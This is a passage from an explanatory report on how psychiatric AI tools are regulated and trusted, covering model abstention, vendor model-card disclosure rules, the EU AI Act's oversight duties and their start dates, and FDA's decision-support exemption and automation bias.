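A model abstains when it gives no answer. Suppose a model gives each child a score from 0 to 1. With a single cutoff at 0.5, children who score 0.51 and 0.95 both get a positive result, though the first is little better than a guess. With cutoffs at 0.2 and 0.8, the model gives an answer only when a score is below 0.2 or above 0.8. Moving the cutoffs further apart usually makes the answers more accurate but leaves more children without an answer.

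Abstention protects patients in a way that explanations don't, because a clinician can't over-rely on a diagnosis she never receives, and she doesn't have to understand the model to know that it has reached its limits. But an indeterminate result shouldn't reassure her, since about one in five children who received one had autism. Abstention also doesn't help her spot errors in the results the model does give. Of the 78 positive results, 15 were wrong, and they carried the same label as the 63 correct ones.

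Seven clinicians later used Canvas Dx with 80 children. It gave a definite answer for 52.5 percent of them, and each one matched the clinician's final diagnosis. This agreement is encouraging, but the tool was part of the evaluation, so its answer may have influenced the diagnosis.

The accuracy figures could also go out of date. A later clearance, which Innolitics summarizes, lets the company update the model and its thresholds under a plan it agreed in advance with FDA. Updates could improve the tool, but a clinician would need current figures to know how much to trust a positive result.

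A company with a depression tool would find it harder to do the same, because clinicians often disagree about that diagnosis. The company could require several psychiatrists to agree on each diagnosis, but it would then be testing the tool mostly on clear cases. It could instead measure whether patients recover, as the trials of Aifred and PETRUSHKA did.

### What health-record vendors must disclose

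Many hospitals get their predictive tools from the company that supplies their electronic records. Since January 2025, separate federal rules have required vendors of certified record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply. The rules list 31 items, including the tool's purpose, its inputs, the data used to develop it, how the developer tested it for accuracy and fairness, and how often the developer updates it. People often call a summary of this kind a model card.

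In December 2025, the federal office that sets these rules proposed removing the model-card requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation. Before relying on the list, a hospital should confirm what its vendor must currently disclose.

The information helps a hospital audit a tool more than it helps a psychiatrist decide about one patient. For example, a hospital's safety team could see that a vendor had never tested its suicide-risk score on people over 65, and run that test before clinicians start using the score. Disclosure also doesn't guarantee quality, because a vendor can report that it has no results from other hospitals and still comply.

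### The EU's duties, and when they begin

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on developers of "high-risk" systems and the hospitals that use them. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover each system's accuracy and known risks.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and interpret, disregard or override its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

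Whether a psychiatric tool is high-risk usually depends on medical device law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, which includes most software meant to inform diagnosis or treatment. A suicide-risk score or an LLM sold for psychiatric diagnosis would normally be high-risk. The written depression rule, the most readable of the three tools, probably wouldn't be, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. These duties then wouldn't apply to it, though it could still be a medical device.

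The Act also lists high-risk uses separately in Annex III. The list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so it could cover a score used to decide which suicidal patients an emergency department sees first. It doesn't include most tools that psychiatrists use in ordinary clinics.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

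| Duty | Who must act | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and oversight, medical devices | Developers and hospitals | August 2, 2028 |
| Transparency and oversight, Annex III uses | Developers and hospitals | December 2, 2027 |
| Explanation of individual decisions, Annex III uses only | Hospitals | In practice, December 2, 2027 |
| Support for staff's AI literacy | Developers and hospitals | Already applies |

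Older systems are also exempt from the new duties until they are significantly changed. For example, a company that puts a diagnostic program on the market in July 2028 can keep selling the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if they haven't changed, and this deadline may cover many public hospitals.

The European Commission may also narrow the AI Act's duties on medical devices before they take effect. By August 2027, it has to specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements there, including Articles 13 and 14. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* lists medical devices among the affected sectors. Device law already covers instructions and user error in general terms, so the Commission will have to decide whether that is as protective as a rule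 that names automation bias.

The literacy duty once required developers and hospitals to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. It now requires them only to take measures to support that knowledge, and they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Article 86, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces, gives patients their own right to ask for an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The hospital must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only Annex III uses, so it doesn't extend to a patient whose psychiatrist consulted an ordinary diagnostic tool. Even when the right applies, a hospital could probably comply by stating that a score had moved the patient down the queue and a nurse had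 confirmed this, without explaining how the model produced the score.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, argues that the right matters only where the EU's data protection law doesn't already provide an explanation. That older law covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which seems to exclude decision support. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a patient whose psychiatrist routinely follows an AI tool's score might have a stronger claim to an explanation than one whose psychiatrist questions it.

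### A chance to review is not a review

The American test, in the Cures Act, depends on what the developer intends, so a tool could meet all four conditions even if every psychiatrist in a clinic accepts its first suggestion without reviewing the basis for it. Clinicians who do review the basis may still miss a mistake, as many did when researchers gave them wrong advice about antidepressants.

If FDA regulates a tool, the agency can examine the evidence that it works. If the tool is exempt because clinicians can check its advice, FDA doesn't have to see that evidence before the tool goes on sale. The psychiatrist is then expected to judge a validation study herself and also check the advice for each patient. She is poorly placed to judge the study, and she may skip both tasks in a 20-minute appointment.

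FDA says in its guidance that automation bias can lead users to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. It considers the bias worst in urgent decisions, so it refuses the exemption to software meant for them. It also tells developers to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader, and says that some may need to test whether users can review the basis in practice. Congress allowed the government to bring a type of exempt software back under regulation if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely. The health department must also report every two years on the risks and benefits of exempt software, as FDA explains in one such report.

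Others think FDA already asks for too much. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, said it imposed conditions that the law doesn't contain and held back useful software. There is also a practical case for the exemption, which covers reminders, drug-interaction warnings and links to guidelines. FDA could hardly review every one of them, and a psychiatrist warned that two drugs interact can look up the interaction in a minute.

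That defense works well when a clinician can compare the advice with something outside the software. It is much weaker for a suicide-risk score.

Regulators could make the fourth condition more demanding without requiring readable models. The FDA mentions usability testing in its guidance but doesn't ask developers to plant errors in the test cases and report how many clinicians caught. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closer because it requires a design that lets people stay aware of automation bias, but a developer might try to satisfy it with an on-screen warning.
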